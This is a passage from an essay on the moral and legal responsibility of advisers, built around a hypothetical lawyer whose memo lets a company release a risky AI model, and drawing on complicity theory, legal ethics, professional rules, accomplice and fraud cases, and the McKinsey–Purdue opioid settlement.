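But counsel could have known that lawyers are prone to this bias and taken precautions, even though she could not feel it herself. A driver with poor eyesight may honestly see nothing in the road, but he could have put his glasses on. Counsel could have asked a colleague to argue that the clause did apply, or written down the weaknesses of her own reading before signing. Spamann cites an experiment in which writing down weaknesses eliminated the bias, although the participants were not lawyers and the question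 was not a legal one.

Sincerity reduces counsel's blame, because she has not deceived anyone, but she is still to blame for how she inquired. Philosophers sometimes use "benighting act" for an earlier act that leaves someone ignorant when it matters. Counsel's benighting act was to stop looking once she found the answer the executive wanted. Good faith requires an honest inquiry as well as a sincere belief, and her inquiry was not honest. If she noticed how relieved she was to find the argument and signed anyway, she was reckless.

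Wilful blindness is worse than motivated reasoning, in which someone asks the question but judges the answers unevenly. A wilfully blind counsel suspects that the engineers would tell her that users press the button without reading anything, so she doesn't call them. She has kept herself ignorant so that she can use her ignorance as an excuse, and it would be strange to accept it. She is about as much to blame as if she had known.

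### Kutz and the shared project

The lawyer's state of mind may matter because it shows that she joined in the release. In the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz's account of complicity, a person is accountable for a wrong that others do if she intentionally participates in it, whether or not her part made any difference. To participate, she must act intending to do her part in something that a group does together.

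Kutz's example is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. So many bombers took part that an individual airman could truthfully say he had no effect on the number of people killed. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an essay on his book, argues that the airman still has a permanent moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacks. We would think something was wrong with him if he said he didn't care what happened because he had made no difference. The connection requires things like regret and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war.

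Many company lawyers are much like the airman. If counsel attends the launch meetings and thinks of the release as something "we" are doing, she is participating in it. On Kutz's principle, she is accountable even if the executive had already decided and never opened the memo, and even if another lawyer would have written it.

Kutz's principle works less well for an outside lawyer who answers the question for a fee and doesn't care whether the company releases the model. She may be doing her part only in legal research. It would be odd if she could escape responsibility by caring less about her client, especially if she knew that her memo removed the last obstacle to the release. Lawson (2013) would extend the principle to people who knowingly participate in a collective harm. This would cover the outside lawyer if writing a memo counts as participating, which she would probably deny.

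### Lepora and Goodin's four factors

For Lepora and Goodin, complicity is an act that contributes, or at least could contribute, to someone else's wrong, even if the two people share no project. The accomplice must act voluntarily and must know, or be to blame for not knowing, that she is contributing and that the other person's act is wrong. How much she is to blame then depends on how bad that wrong is, how responsible she is for her contribution, how large the contribution is, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

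*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary by Joseph Reagle, gives the formula as:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

An accomplice bears no responsibility, and therefore no blame, if she did not act voluntarily or if she neither knew nor should have known what she was contributing to. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not to blame for it. The size of a contribution depends partly on how essential it was, how close it was to the harm in the chain of causes, and whether the accomplice helped make the plan.

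In the hospital case, suppose the badness of releasing the model without the safeguards is 10 and the memo's contribution is 0.4. These numbers are invented, and only the order of the results matters. If counsel knew everything but did not share the executive's purpose, her responsibility is 1 and her blame is 1 × 10 × 0.4 = 4. If she was reckless, her responsibility might be 0.6 and her blame 2.4. If she was negligent, they might be 0.3 and 1.2. The sincere but biased counsel falls between the reckless and negligent cases, and the careful counsel who made a blameless error gets zero. If counsel knew everything and also shared the purpose of evading the rule, and that purpose has a strength of 3, her blame rises to 4 + 3 = 7.

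The formula doesn't multiply shared purpose by badness, so wanting to help a client evade a trivial filing rule adds as much blame as wanting to help one evade a rule that protects hospitals. This would be easy to fix. A more serious problem is that Lepora and Goodin judge how essential a contribution was partly by asking whether the harm would have happened without it in similar circumstances. Counsel's blame therefore falls if a colleague would have signed the same memo, and a profession full of willing lawyers again reduces the blame on each of them.

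The two accounts disagree most clearly about three versions of counsel:

- The executive released the model an hour before the memo arrived. For Lepora and Goodin, the memo could not have contributed to the release, so counsel was not complicit in it, although she may be to blame for writing a bad memo. For Kutz, she is accountable as a member of the team.
- An indifferent outside lawyer knew everything, and her memo was decisive. Lepora and Goodin blame her as much as a company lawyer with the same knowledge. Kutz's principle may not apply to her at all.
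- A careful company lawyer made a blameless error. Lepora and Goodin do not blame her. On a broad reading of Kutz, she is still accountable, because she meant to do her part in a release that turned out to be wrong.

Lepora and Goodin seem to be right about the outside lawyer, and this matters because many advisers are in her position. Kutz's view of the careful lawyer is more plausible if accountability does not have to mean blame. It would be natural for her to feel terrible and want to explain herself to the families, and disturbing if she did not care.

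### Why blame is not a fixed sum

Blomberg rejects the pie model, in which counsel and the executive divide a fixed amount of blame, as the word "share" suggests they do. Lepora and Goodin give another reason to reject it. They connect each person's blame to the badness of the wrong and see no direct connection between one person's blame and the other's.

They illustrate this with Sam, who threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim shoots her. He has done the worse thing, but under duress, so Sam is more to blame. If an accomplice's blame were a fraction of the killer's, Jim's excuse would also reduce Sam's blame, which is absurd.

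An adviser can do something similar with a dishonest memo. Suppose counsel knew that the clause applied but wrote that it did not, and the executive reasonably trusted her. The executive has a good excuse, but it doesn't reduce counsel's blame. If a more careful executive would have seen through the memo, then both are to blame. Counsel may also have wronged the executive, not only the patients. Blomberg suggests that Stringer may be to blame for the additional wrong of corrupting Omar, since he made Omar blameworthy too.

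The executive's blame can also increase without reducing counsel's. Suppose counsel writes a permissive memo in 90 percent of the cases where a clause does not apply, and in 60 percent of the cases where it does. An executive who initially thinks both possibilities equally likely should be only 60 percent confident that the clause does not apply after reading a permissive memo, because 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. If she knows how easily counsel approves things and still treats the memo as certain, she is to blame for that, but counsel is just as much to blame as before for the easy approval.

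Compensation is divided among those responsible, so if the families are owed a million dollars, whatever counsel pays reduces what the executive has to pay. But if the families are furious with the executive and learn about the memo a year later, they can become furious with counsel too without having been unfair to the executive. In *On complicity and compromise*, a précis of their book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) say that people who commit a wrong together each bear full responsibility for its outcomes. Counsel is usually less involved than a joint wrongdoer, unless she helped to plan the release.

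Blame does not multiply absurdly without a fixed total, because although a hundred people may have had something to do with the release, most of them knew and contributed very little. For example, the assistant who corrected the spelling in counsel's memo had no reason to wonder what "human direction" meant, and he would be no more to blame if everyone above him had an excuse.

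## Does a professional role excuse the adviser?

Counsel in the hospital case might admit that she foresaw trouble but say that she was only doing her job. The company hired her to interpret rules, employs other people to guard against hackers, and left the decision to the executive. Thompson rejects this third claim, that an adviser who did what the job requires has nothing further to answer for.

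The claim that a professional role excuses the adviser has some merit, because roles change what people may do. A defence lawyer who helps to free a man she thinks is guilty has done nothing wrong, while a neighbour who hid him from the police probably has. A lawyer whose opinion enables a risky deployment has to show that her role protects her in the same way.

### The standard view

Lawyers have worked out the excuse of a professional role in more detail than other advisers. Legal ethicists usually summarize the standard view of the lawyer's role in three principles. A lawyer should advance her client's interests within the law (partisanship). She should not judge the morality of what the client wants, as long as it is lawful (neutrality). If she follows both principles, neither she nor anyone else should regard her as a wrongdoer (non-accountability).

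Rule 1.2(b) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct is close to the last principle. *The Role of Attorney Conscience*, an article that defends the standard view, quotes this rule, under which representing a client is not an endorsement of the client's views or activities. The rule protects lawyers who take unpopular clients, but it doesn't answer the charge that counsel helped to make an attack on a hospital possible, since she could have done so without endorsing the attack.

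Stephen Pepper (1986), in *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role*, defends the standard view by appealing to autonomy, equality and diversity. People depend on the law to do many things, such as make a will, start a business or get divorced. The law is open to everyone in principle, but it is too complicated for most people to use without a lawyer. If lawyers help only with plans they approve of, their approval limits what clients can do. For example, if the only lawyer in a small town refuses to handle divorces because he disapproves of them, a woman there in effect loses a right the legislature gave her, while a richer woman could hire a lawyer in the city.

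In *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), Harvard law professor Charles Fried asked whether a lawyer who follows the traditional conception of her role leads a life worthy of respect. He claimed that "justice is not all" and that people may give part of their concern to whomever they choose (quoted in Kennedy's 2025 tribute to him). Parents, for example, may buy shoes for their own daughter even though other children need shoes more, and most people think well of them for it. Fried thought a lawyer is a "special-purpose friend" who takes on the client's interests within the legal system. She may not lie or cheat for the client, because those would be her own wrongs. But if the client exercises a legal right and somebody suffers, Fried mostly blames the system that created the right.

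Defenders also appeal to trust. A manager who expects the company's lawyer to moralize will be vague about what the new model can do, and the lawyer will give worse advice. Outsiders can benefit too, since a lawyer can't talk a client out of a plan she never hears about.

### Wasserstrom, Luban and Simon

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom attacked the standard view in the 1970s, after the Watergate scandal had implicated many lawyers. In one of his examples, a client wants to set up a company to make and promote something harmful but legal, such as cigarettes. On the standard view, the lawyer should prepare the papers. Wasserstrom could accept much of this attitude in criminal defence, but he worried that lawyers who carry it into all their work come to live in a "simplified moral world" that is often amoral.

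Legal training cannot explain all of the Watergate scandal, because many of the people involved were not lawyers. Professional roles may still help explain it, because the non-lawyers had roles too. A presidential aide can tell himself that his job is to serve the president just as easily as a lawyer can.

David Luban, a philosopher who writes on legal ethics, thinks Pepper's argument confuses the value of choosing with the value of what people choose. It is good that people can decide for themselves whether to break a promise, but it doesn't follow that breaking it is good or that anyone should help. In his reply to Pepper, *The Lysistratian Prerogative* (1986), Luban defends the lawyer's freedom to refuse. (In Aristophanes' play, Lysistrata persuades the women of Greece to refuse sex to their husbands until the men end a war.) He cites an old biography of Abraham Lincoln, in which Lincoln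 turns down a client with a valid claim to $600. Lincoln told the man that he could probably win the case, but that the money would come from a widow with six children, and advised him to try making $600 some other way.

Pepper can answer that if every lawyer acted like Lincoln, the country would be an oligarchy of lawyers. But lawyers disagree with one another, so a client refused by one can usually find another. Pepper's worry is serious for the woman in the small town, but much less so for an AI company with a large legal budget. Counsel's refusal would have deprived the company of very little, but that doesn't excuse her for writing the memo, as the earlier example of the replacement lawyer showed.

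Luban also examines the role excuse as a chain of justifications. The lawyer justifies her act by a duty to her client, the duty by her role, the role by the legal system, and the legal system by the good it does. The excuse is only as strong as its weakest step. In a criminal trial the steps are fairly strong, because the accused faces a government with police and prisons and needs somebody entirely on his side. It is much harder to explain why society needs such partisan help for a company that wants to avoid its own safety rule.

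Fried's comparison of a lawyer to a friend also suits a company lawyer poorly, since she draws a salary from a corporation and can hardly be its friend. Even real friendship wouldn't excuse her, because a good friend doesn't look for the most favourable definition of "fit" when someone who has had six beers asks whether he is fit to drive.

William Simon, another critic, thinks lawyers should do whatever seems likely to promote justice in the circumstances. By justice he mainly means the legal merits, including the purposes behind the rules, so he isn't telling lawyers simply to follow their consciences. Tucsa (2014), in *Legal Ethics as a Moral Idea*, calls this a "substantive contextual judgment" view. How much the lawyer must do herself depends on how well everyone else is doing their part. She can leave more to a competent court and a good opposing lawyer, but she has to take more care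 that the result is right if a tired official will sign anything she puts in front of him.

### From the courtroom to the office

Simon's point is particularly damaging for advisers because they often work with nobody on the other side. In *The Rule of Law and Legal-Process Reasons in Attorney Advising* (2019), Wendel notes that courts never consider the vast majority of legal questions in clients' transactions. In practice, the lawyer's advice is the law that the client follows.

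Spamann's law students tended to favour whichever side they had represented. In court, lawyers with that bias at least argue against each other before someone less biased. When an executive consults counsel, nobody argues that the clause applies and nobody hears both sides, so she mistakes one advocate's view for a judge's.

Courts also mostly deal with things that have already happened. A trial lawyer who wins with a bad argument may free a guilty man, which matters, but the crime has already been committed. A bad argument in counsel's memo helps cause harm that has not yet happened. The people who will suffer it have no lawyer to argue their side, and because the memo is confidential, they don't know there is anything to contest.

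Luban suggests a test for candid advice that takes this into account. The lawyer's analysis should be more or less the same as it would have been if the client had wanted the opposite answer. Counsel's memo ought to pass this test, although a trial lawyer's brief is supposed to fail it. The memo fails if she would have called the argument about the button weak at a company that wanted the clause to apply.

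For government lawyers, it also isn't obvious who the client is. Of the two approaches Radack (2006) describes in *Tortured Legal Ethics*, the agency approach treats a government department like any private client. She recalls that a Justice Department ethics office where she once worked often said, "If it's legal, it's ethical." Supporters of the agency approach argue that it keeps discretion with senior officials, whom the public can hold to account, rather than with junior lawyers. This argument is decent when the public can see the advice, but much weaker when the opinion is secret.

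Under the public interest approach, lawyers also comment on whether a policy is wise and moral. Radack would give this approach priority when a government adviser faces a "morally perilous question", roughly a moral question on which lives depend. To identify such questions, she borrows the test that American courts use for cruel and unusual punishment and looks for a consensus in legislation, international law and expert opinion. The lawyer has to find agreement only that the question is perilous, not on its answer, and this should be easy for most questions of life and death.

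### Wendel's alternative

Wendel agrees with the critics that the standard view lets lawyers treat the law as an obstacle to get around. He thinks lawyers owe fidelity to the law, but he doesn't want them to replace the client's wishes with their own morality.

Wendel's reason is that citizens disagree deeply about what is right but still have to live together. Fair procedures let them settle on laws that people can accept even when they think a particular law is mistaken. A lawyer who twists a law to suit her client or her own conscience single-handedly reopens a question that the community had settled. Wendel therefore wants lawyers to protect what the law entitles their clients to, which may be less than the clients want. His *Moral Judgment and Professional Legitimation* describes the lawyer's characteristic skill as applying legal norms, not primarily exercising ethical discretion.

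Wendel accepts that a law may have several reasonable but incompatible readings, but he says the lawyer must be able to support hers with reasons that a good-faith interpreter could accept. His example of lawyers failing to do this is Enron, an American energy company that used outside entities to hide hundreds of millions of dollars of debt. In a comparison he quotes, the accounting rules define a duck as something with yellow feet, a white covering and an orange beak. The company paints a dog, sticks a plastic beak on it and asks its accountants to agree that it is a duck, and they agree.

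The confirmation button in counsel's memo gives only the appearance of human direction. Whoever wrote "without human direction" presumably wanted a person to understand and steer what the model was doing, and a user who clicks "continue" forty times in a row does neither.

But Wendel's theory doesn't fit the hospital case perfectly, because a company's safety framework is not a law. No legislature passed it to settle a public disagreement, and the company could delete the clause at any time. The democratic reason for fidelity therefore doesn't apply, at least unless a statute requires the company to follow its framework. The adviser still seems to have a duty to read the clause in good faith, because the executive asked what it means, and engineers and customers rely on the company to follow it. If the company wants an exception, it can write one openly and defend it.

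A lawyer can also be faithful to the law and still help do something awful. The law allows Wasserstrom's cigarette company, so Wendel's theory gives the company's lawyer no grounds to object. Archibald Cox, a Watergate special prosecutor, thought that lawyers should sometimes tell powerful clients that a plan is legal but "a rotten thing to do". Wendel leaves less room for such advice, but he thinks that a lawyer who was right to help may still have wronged someone and may owe some kind of atonement, such as working against injustice elsewhere.

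The theory also depends on the law being worth the lawyer's loyalty. Tucsa retells the case of a German woman who was having an affair during the Second World War and, to get rid of her husband, reported him for insulting Hitler, which was a crime. A court sentenced him to death, although the authorities seem to have sent him to the front instead. After the war, she argued that she had acted within the law of the time, but a court convicted her. A lawyer could have told her, accurately, that the statute covered her husband's remarks. Wendel can reply that he defends fidelity only to legitimate law. But someone must then judge whether the law is legitimate, and a lawyer who does so relies on something very like her conscience.

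### Conscience or craft?

Wendel and Michael Hatfield, another law professor, argued about this over the August 2002 memo on interrogating terrorism suspects, which John Yoo drafted and Jay Bybee signed at the Office of Legal Counsel. Hatfield (2009), in *Professionalizing Moral Deference*, notes that to many people the memo looked like protection from future prosecution, not an honest attempt to restrain illegal conduct. He blames the way the profession shapes lawyers, which he thinks teaches them to override their moral intuitions. On his account, the memo's authors began by accepting that justifying torture was a morally acceptable goal, and this bad moral judgment led them to a bad legal argument. He wants lawyers to choose their work on moral grounds and accept personal moral accountability for it.

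Wendel (2009), in *Deference to Clients and Obedience to Law*, agrees that the authors were not trying in good faith to find out what the law required, but he thinks Hatfield's remedy would make things worse. If the authors sincerely believed that harsh interrogation would save lives, they were already following their consciences, and the law should have stopped them. Vischer (2009), in *Professionalizing Moral Engagement*, also sees some evidence that Yoo's moral intuition shaped his analysis, but doesn't conclude that lawyers should ignore such intuitions. He thinks a lawyer's moral discomfort should lead her to examine the morality of her work rather than settle the question.

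Hatfield (2010), in *The Effect of Legal Professionalization on Moral Reasoning*, replied that he had asked how legal training affects lawyers' moral reasoning, but both critics had instead addressed how moral reasoning should affect legal reasoning.

Wendel has a point, because an adviser decides both what the rule means and whether to help, and the two decisions are easy to confuse. Suppose counsel believes that the model will speed up cancer research and that every week of delay will lead to deaths. She feels morally bound to find that the clause doesn't apply, so she does. Wendel's criticism is right in this case, because counsel has misled the executive about the rule, however noble her motives.

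Now suppose the drafters carelessly left a gap in the clause, so that any competent lawyer would say it doesn't cover the model. Counsel says so in a memo. She also knows from the hacking tests that the model is dangerous, but she doesn't mention it because nobody asked. Her legal reasoning is sound. Hatfield's theory can still explain why her silence is troubling, which Wendel's has difficulty doing.

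Bad advice is therefore usually a failure of craft, though a lawyer can give correct advice and still fail in conscience. The reckless counsel failed as a lawyer by leaving her doubts out of the memo, and we can say so without judging her morals. Craft is also easier to check than conscience, because another lawyer can assess it by reading the memo. But Hatfield is probably right that the two are connected, because a lawyer who has stopped caring what her advice is for has less reason to look hard for the argument against it.

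### When everyone does their job

Thompson accepts that roles matter and objects only to making them the sole test of responsibility. The hospital case shows why he is right. The company can ask counsel only to interpret the clause and the analyst only to measure the model's abilities, so that nobody's job includes asking whether criminals can press buttons. If doing the assigned job were enough to excuse an adviser, the company could excuse all its advisers by defining their jobs narrowly.

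A professional role is also a weaker excuse when other people aren't filling theirs. Suppose a company assigns one adviser to argue for every launch and another to argue against. The first can be as one-sided as she likes. If the second leaves and the company doesn't replace him, her job description stays the same, but she no longer has the same excuse for following it.

A role can still reduce what an adviser has to find out. Counsel doesn't need to run the hacking tests herself, and she can normally trust the engineers who did. But if she learns something alarming, she can't ignore it just because it belongs to another department.

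Philosophers who publish recommendations about practical questions make similar excuses. They say they didn't mean the paper as advice, that it would make no difference anyway, or that they wrote it only for colleagues. The last excuse has some merit, since scholars need to be able to follow an argument to an unpleasant conclusion. But it doesn't apply to a philosopher who joins a government commission, because she knows that officials may act on what she writes.

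Dan Brock, who worked on an American presidential commission on medical ethics in the early 1980s, concluded that the roles of scholar and government adviser conflict. He thought a scholar should follow the truth wherever it leads, but a philosopher in government has to care first about the consequences of what she says. Lawyers can't adopt this view as easily, because a lawyer who slants her reading of a statute for fear of what the client will do with it has deceived the client. She can achieve most of what Brock wants by reporting the law accurately and then describing the likely consequences.

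### What the Model Rules require

The profession's rules allow her to write that paragraph. The Model Rules are a template, and as Wendel notes, state courts adopt the rules that bind lawyers, so the details vary. Anyone who uses the lawyer's role as an excuse should at least have met the role's requirements, which are more demanding than the standard view suggests.

Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer to exercise independent professional judgment and give candid advice, and it allows her to refer to moral, economic, social and political factors as well as the law. Because the rule permits moral advice without requiring it, counsel can say that her role didn't oblige her to mention hospitals, but not that it forbade her to. However, a memo that hides a serious doubt fails the rule's requirement of candour.

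Rule 1.13 covers lawyers who work for organisations. A company's lawyer represents the company itself, not the executive who asked for the memo. She must act in the company's interest if she knows that someone in the company is violating a legal duty to it, or breaking the law in a way that could be attributed to it, and this is likely to injure the company substantially. This normally means reporting the matter to someone more senior and, if necessary, to the board. If the board fails to deal with a clear violation of law, she may in some circumstances disclose it outside the company.

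This duty would have done little to protect the patients, because it applies only when the company faces substantial injury. It also covers only breaches of law, and breaking a voluntary safety framework may not be one. The rule doesn't stop counsel from telling the board anyway, and the board would probably want to know.

Under Rule 1.16, a lawyer must withdraw if continuing would break the rules or the law. Since 2023 the rule has also required her to look into the facts before she takes on a client and as the work goes on. She may withdraw if the client insists on something she finds repugnant or fundamentally disagrees with. The profession therefore doesn't require her to ignore her conscience, although for a company lawyer withdrawing may mean resigning, and her duty of confidentiality continues after she leaves.

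Rule 1.6 contains an exception to that duty. A lawyer may reveal confidential information as far as she reasonably believes necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The official comment gives the example of a client who has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. The harm need not be immediate if there is a present and substantial threat that someone will suffer it later. Disclosure is optional in most states, but a few, including Illinois, require it.

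It is unclear whether this exception would have covered counsel. Before the release, she could not have named a victim or a date, and in the earlier invented example a release had only a one in ten chance of causing serious harm. A cautious lawyer would probably have told no one outside the company. But counsel needed no exception to tell the executive everything she knew about the risk, because the executive was entitled to hear it.

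## When is an adviser legally liable, and where does the law part from ethics?

The families in the hospital case may not be satisfied with an explanation from counsel. They could ask a prosecutor to charge her, or they could sue her for damages. Both attempts would probably fail, even if the families could show that she hid serious doubts about the clause.

### Accomplices

A prosecutor would probably start with accomplice liability, which allows a court to convict one person of a crime that someone else committed. Under the American rule, as Kadish (1997) states it in *Reckless Complicity*, a person is guilty of another's crime if she intentionally helps or encourages him to do the criminal act. Someone who lends a burglar a ladder and someone who talks him into the burglary can both be guilty of it. An adviser's opinion could help a client by showing him how to do something, or encourage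 him to go ahead.

An accomplice is also guilty only if the person she helped committed a crime. If the executive committed no crime by releasing the model, counsel can't be the executive's accomplice, however bad the memo was. Breaking a company's own safety framework is usually not a crime. The people who shut down the hospital's systems did commit crimes, but counsel never meant to help them.

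Courts disagree about whether an accomplice must intend to further the crime or whether knowingly helping is enough. In *People v. Beeman*, a California case that Kadish discusses, a man described the layout and contents of his sister-in-law's home to two others, knowing that they planned to burgle it. He claimed he had not meant to help them. The trial judge told the jury that his knowledge was enough to convict him, but the state supreme court reversed the conviction, holding that the law also required intent to encourage or assist the burglary. Most American jurisdictions seem to require this intent. A minority accept knowledge alone, mainly for serious crimes.

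Recklessness is almost never enough to make someone guilty of a crime that another person commits. In one of Kadish's examples, a bedridden employee wants some papers from his employer's safe, so he gives the combination to a known burglar. The employee realises that the burglar may come back and rob the safe, and the burglar does. The employee was reckless, but he is not guilty of burglary because he did not intend the theft. Kadish finds this puzzling, since a person who recklessly causes a death directly can be guilty of manslaughter.

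The main exception applies to people who are already accomplices in some other crime. In *People v. Luparello*, a man told his helpers to get information from someone "at any cost". When they failed, one of them waited outside the victim's home and shot him dead. A California court upheld the man's conviction for first-degree murder, although he had not planned a killing, because the murder was a foreseeable result of the assault he had encouraged. California has since abolished this rule for murder. Kadish objects to the rule because it allows people to be convicted of crimes for which they lacked the required state of mind. Where it survives, a lawyer who knowingly helps with a small fraud may also be guilty of a larger one that foreseeably results from it.

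### When an honest lawyer is wrong

The legal profession's own rule seems much more lenient toward advisers. Model Rule 1.2(d) forbids a lawyer to assist a client in conduct that the lawyer "knows is criminal or fraudulent", but allows the lawyer to help the client make "a good faith effort" to find out what the law means and whether it applies.

In *Advice and Complicity*, Smith (2010) argues that this rule conflicts with accomplice liability. Suppose a client wants to import a chemical that a criminal statute may or may not cover. His lawyer researches the question carefully, concludes that the statute doesn't apply, and prepares the import papers. A court later decides that it does apply. The client has committed a crime, because a mistake about the law is rarely a defence. The lawyer knew what he was going to do and intended to help him. Her honest belief that the import was legal excuses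 her only if the same belief would excuse the client, so she is guilty too. Yet a disciplinary body would clear her, because she acted in good faith.

He thinks choosing just one of the two standards would be a mistake. If courts convict lawyers for honest errors, lawyers will be afraid to advise on unclear laws, where clients most need advice. If good faith always protects lawyers, they have an immunity that other helpers lack, under a rule that lawyers wrote for themselves.

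The conflict may be narrower than Smith suggests. In a state like California, an accomplice must want the other person to do the act. The lawyer who prepared the import papers presumably wanted the import to go ahead, but a lawyer who answered a question for a fee may not have cared whether the client acted. The risk of liability is therefore greatest for lawyers who join in the client's project, as many company lawyers do. Smith also gives no example of a court convicting a lawyer who honestly and reasonably misread the law.

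In his main examples, critics thought the lawyers had deliberately given bad advice or had at least stopped being neutral. One is the Office of Legal Counsel's interrogation memos, and another is the law firm Vinson & Elkins's work for Enron. When an Enron vice president questioned some of the company's transactions, Enron asked the firm to review its disclosures, although the firm had helped prepare them. The firm's nine-page report recommended no further investigation and described the problem as "bad cosmetics". The firm later paid Enron's bankruptcy trustee $30 million. In the third example, the law firm Kaye Scholer told regulators that a savings bank was healthy, although it knew the bank had inflated its earnings. Kaye Scholer paid $41 million without admitting wrongdoing, and claimed that it had been acting as a litigator, who may present the facts in the client's favour.

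To remove the conflict, Smith proposes that a jury should be able to treat a lawyer as an accomplice only if it finds three things:

- She knew what the client planned to do.
- She knew there was a real risk that it was illegal, because the law was unsettled or because the plan resembled an obviously wrongful crime such as torture.
- Her advice was so one-sided, given what she knew, that she can't have been trying to help the client obey the law.

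If releasing the model had been a crime, the reckless counsel would fail this test, because she knew about the release and left out her doubt about the clause. The counsel who stopped looking when she found a convenient argument would pass, because she never noticed the risk.

The test seems roughly right for a criminal charge, but it relies heavily on one-sidedness as evidence of intent. Spamann's law students became one-sided after less than an hour of arguing a case, so an honest lawyer with an ordinary bias may have written the slanted memo that a jury sees. The test also protects a lawyer who warns of the risk, so a cynical adviser could satisfy it by adding a vague warning to a memo that everyone understands as permission.

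### Fraud

Smith thinks fraud law already avoids the conflict, because a person who honestly believes what she says doesn't commit fraud. The two appeals court decisions he relies on support him less clearly than he suggests.

The first case is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Benjamin* (1964). Milton Mende, a promoter, bought a company that had issued its shares in 1919 and owned nothing. He renamed it American Equities and told brokers it had about $6.5 million in assets. American law required sellers to register new shares with regulators but exempted shares issued before the summer of 1933. Mende's lawyer, Martin Benjamin, wrote an opinion addressed "To Whom It May Concern", saying the 1919 shares were exempt and anyone could trade them.

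The exemption did not cover a new offering by someone who controlled the company, and Benjamin's own testimony to regulators showed that he knew this. He must also have known that Mende was taking control, and he knew that Mende was selling the shares. At least one broker would have been reluctant to sell them without the opinion, since he had asked for such a letter.

An accountant, Bernard Howard, supplied the financial statements. He received $200 for two days' work on a report that valued the company at almost $3.7 million, and he never looked at its books. He later stayed with Benjamin at a Beverly Hills hotel, which cut off their food and telephone service because nobody had paid the bill. Howard then wrote a second report, which raised the valuation to $4.6 million.

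Benjamin and Howard argued on appeal that prosecutors had not proved a guilty state of mind. The Second Circuit upheld both convictions, observing that a lawyer's opinion or an accountant's certificate could be a means of inflicting financial loss "more potent than the chisel or the crowbar". It thought the evidence showed that Howard knew his reports were false, and it found the case against Benjamin even broader. It also said that prosecutors did not have to prove actual knowledge. They could instead show that a professional had deliberately closed his eyes to facts he had a duty to see, or had recklessly stated as fact things he knew nothing about.

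The court's standard was lower than Smith says. Smith describes the case as requiring proof that Benjamin actually knew the exemption didn't apply, but the standard also covered wilfully blind advisers and some reckless ones. It still protected a professional who made an ordinary mistake of law. The standard fits counsel quite well if she had no idea whether users really direct the model at every stage but wrote that they do. But fraud also requires a scheme to deceive somebody, and her memo may not have deceived the executive who received it, because he wanted that conclusion.

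In the other case, the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Cavin* (1994), a Louisiana insurance company needed $1.5 million in assets to keep its licence and didn't have them. Its founder, David Ridgeway, borrowed money shortly before each report to regulators and returned it shortly afterwards. He also rented shares supposedly worth $1 million for $10,000 a month and reported that the company owned them. The company's outside lawyer, Gerald Daigle, reviewed the papers. Ridgeway testified that he and Daigle joked about the shares because neither believed they were worth $1 million.

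A jury convicted Daigle of conspiracy and fraud, and the judge sentenced him to five years in prison. Daigle argued that the rules on rented assets had been unclear, so he had not intended to deceive anyone. The appeals court found enough evidence of intent to support most of the convictions. Smith ends the discussion with that ruling and concludes that proof of Daigle's knowledge established his guilt.

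But the Fifth Circuit overturned the convictions. The trial judge had refused to let an experienced commercial lawyer testify for Daigle about rented assets and about lawyers' ethical duties when they deal with regulators, and the appeals court called this reversible error. A lawyer who says nothing to a regulator may be hiding a fraud, or he may be keeping a client's confidence as his profession requires. The jury couldn't easily tell which Daigle was doing without knowing a lawyer's duties.

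The court also cleared another lawyer, John Seago, whose firm had written the insurance company a $1 million cheque without having the money in its account. Seago hoped to get work from the company and said he had expected a cheque from it to arrive first. The judges decided that he had merely written a bad cheque to please a possible client.

Together the cases support a modest version of Smith's claim. Fraud law protects an adviser who sincerely believes her opinion, but courts infer sincerity from circumstances, and a professional can lose that protection without knowing for certain that she is wrong. The implications for advisers who only give advice are less clear, because Benjamin and Daigle had both become planners. Benjamin handled share sales as a "trustee", and Daigle allegedly helped to invent some of the transactions.

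### McKinsey and Purdue Pharma

In December 2024 the consulting firm McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million over its work for Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. The Justice Department said this was the first time a management consulting firm had been held criminally responsible for advice that led a client to commit a crime.

McKinsey worked for Purdue on 75 projects between 2004 and 2019. In 2007, a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to marketing OxyContin as less addictive than other painkillers. In August 2010, Purdue introduced a version of the drug that was harder to abuse, and sales immediately began to fall. Purdue studied the decline and attributed much of it to fewer prescriptions for people abusing the drug and to new safeguards against medically unnecessary prescriptions.

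In May 2013 Purdue hired McKinsey to find ways to raise OxyContin revenue in the near term. The consultants advised Purdue on how to "turbocharge" sales, partly by marketing more intensively to doctors who already prescribed a lot of the drug. Some of those doctors were prescribing it for unsafe and medically unnecessary uses. The consultants also accompanied Purdue's sales representatives on visits, and one noted that a pharmacist had a gun and was shaking, and that abuse was "definitely a huge issue". In August McKinsey's partners presented the plan to members of the family that controlled Purdue and told them it could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The family members endorsed it enthusiastically.

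Prosecutors charged McKinsey's American subsidiary with two crimes. The less serious charge, a misdemeanour, arose from the firm's advice. It was for conspiring with Purdue and others to aid and abet the misbranding of prescription drugs, which here meant supplying them without valid prescriptions, not labelling them falsely. The other charge was a felony, for destroying records to obstruct an investigation.

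The felony charge concerned the conduct of Martin Elling, a senior partner who had directed about 30 of the Purdue projects. In July 2018 he read that state attorneys general were suing a member of Purdue's board. He emailed another partner suggesting they ask the firm's risk committee whether to do anything besides "eliminating all our documents and emails". A forensic examination found that he had removed Purdue material from his laptop. Prosecutors charged him separately with obstruction of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, and he agreed to plead guilty.

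The $650 million had four parts:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | over $231 million |
| Forfeiture of everything Purdue had paid McKinsey from 2004 to 2019 | over $93 million |
| Payment to Virginia's Medicaid fraud unit | $2 million |
| Civil settlement over false claims | over $323 million |

The total was about seven times what McKinsey had earned from Purdue. The civil settlement covered allegations that McKinsey's advice had caused public health programmes to pay for unnecessary prescriptions, and that the firm had misled the Food and Drug Administration about a conflict of interest. McKinsey admitted that it had not told the agency that some consultants were working for both the agency and Purdue at around the same time.

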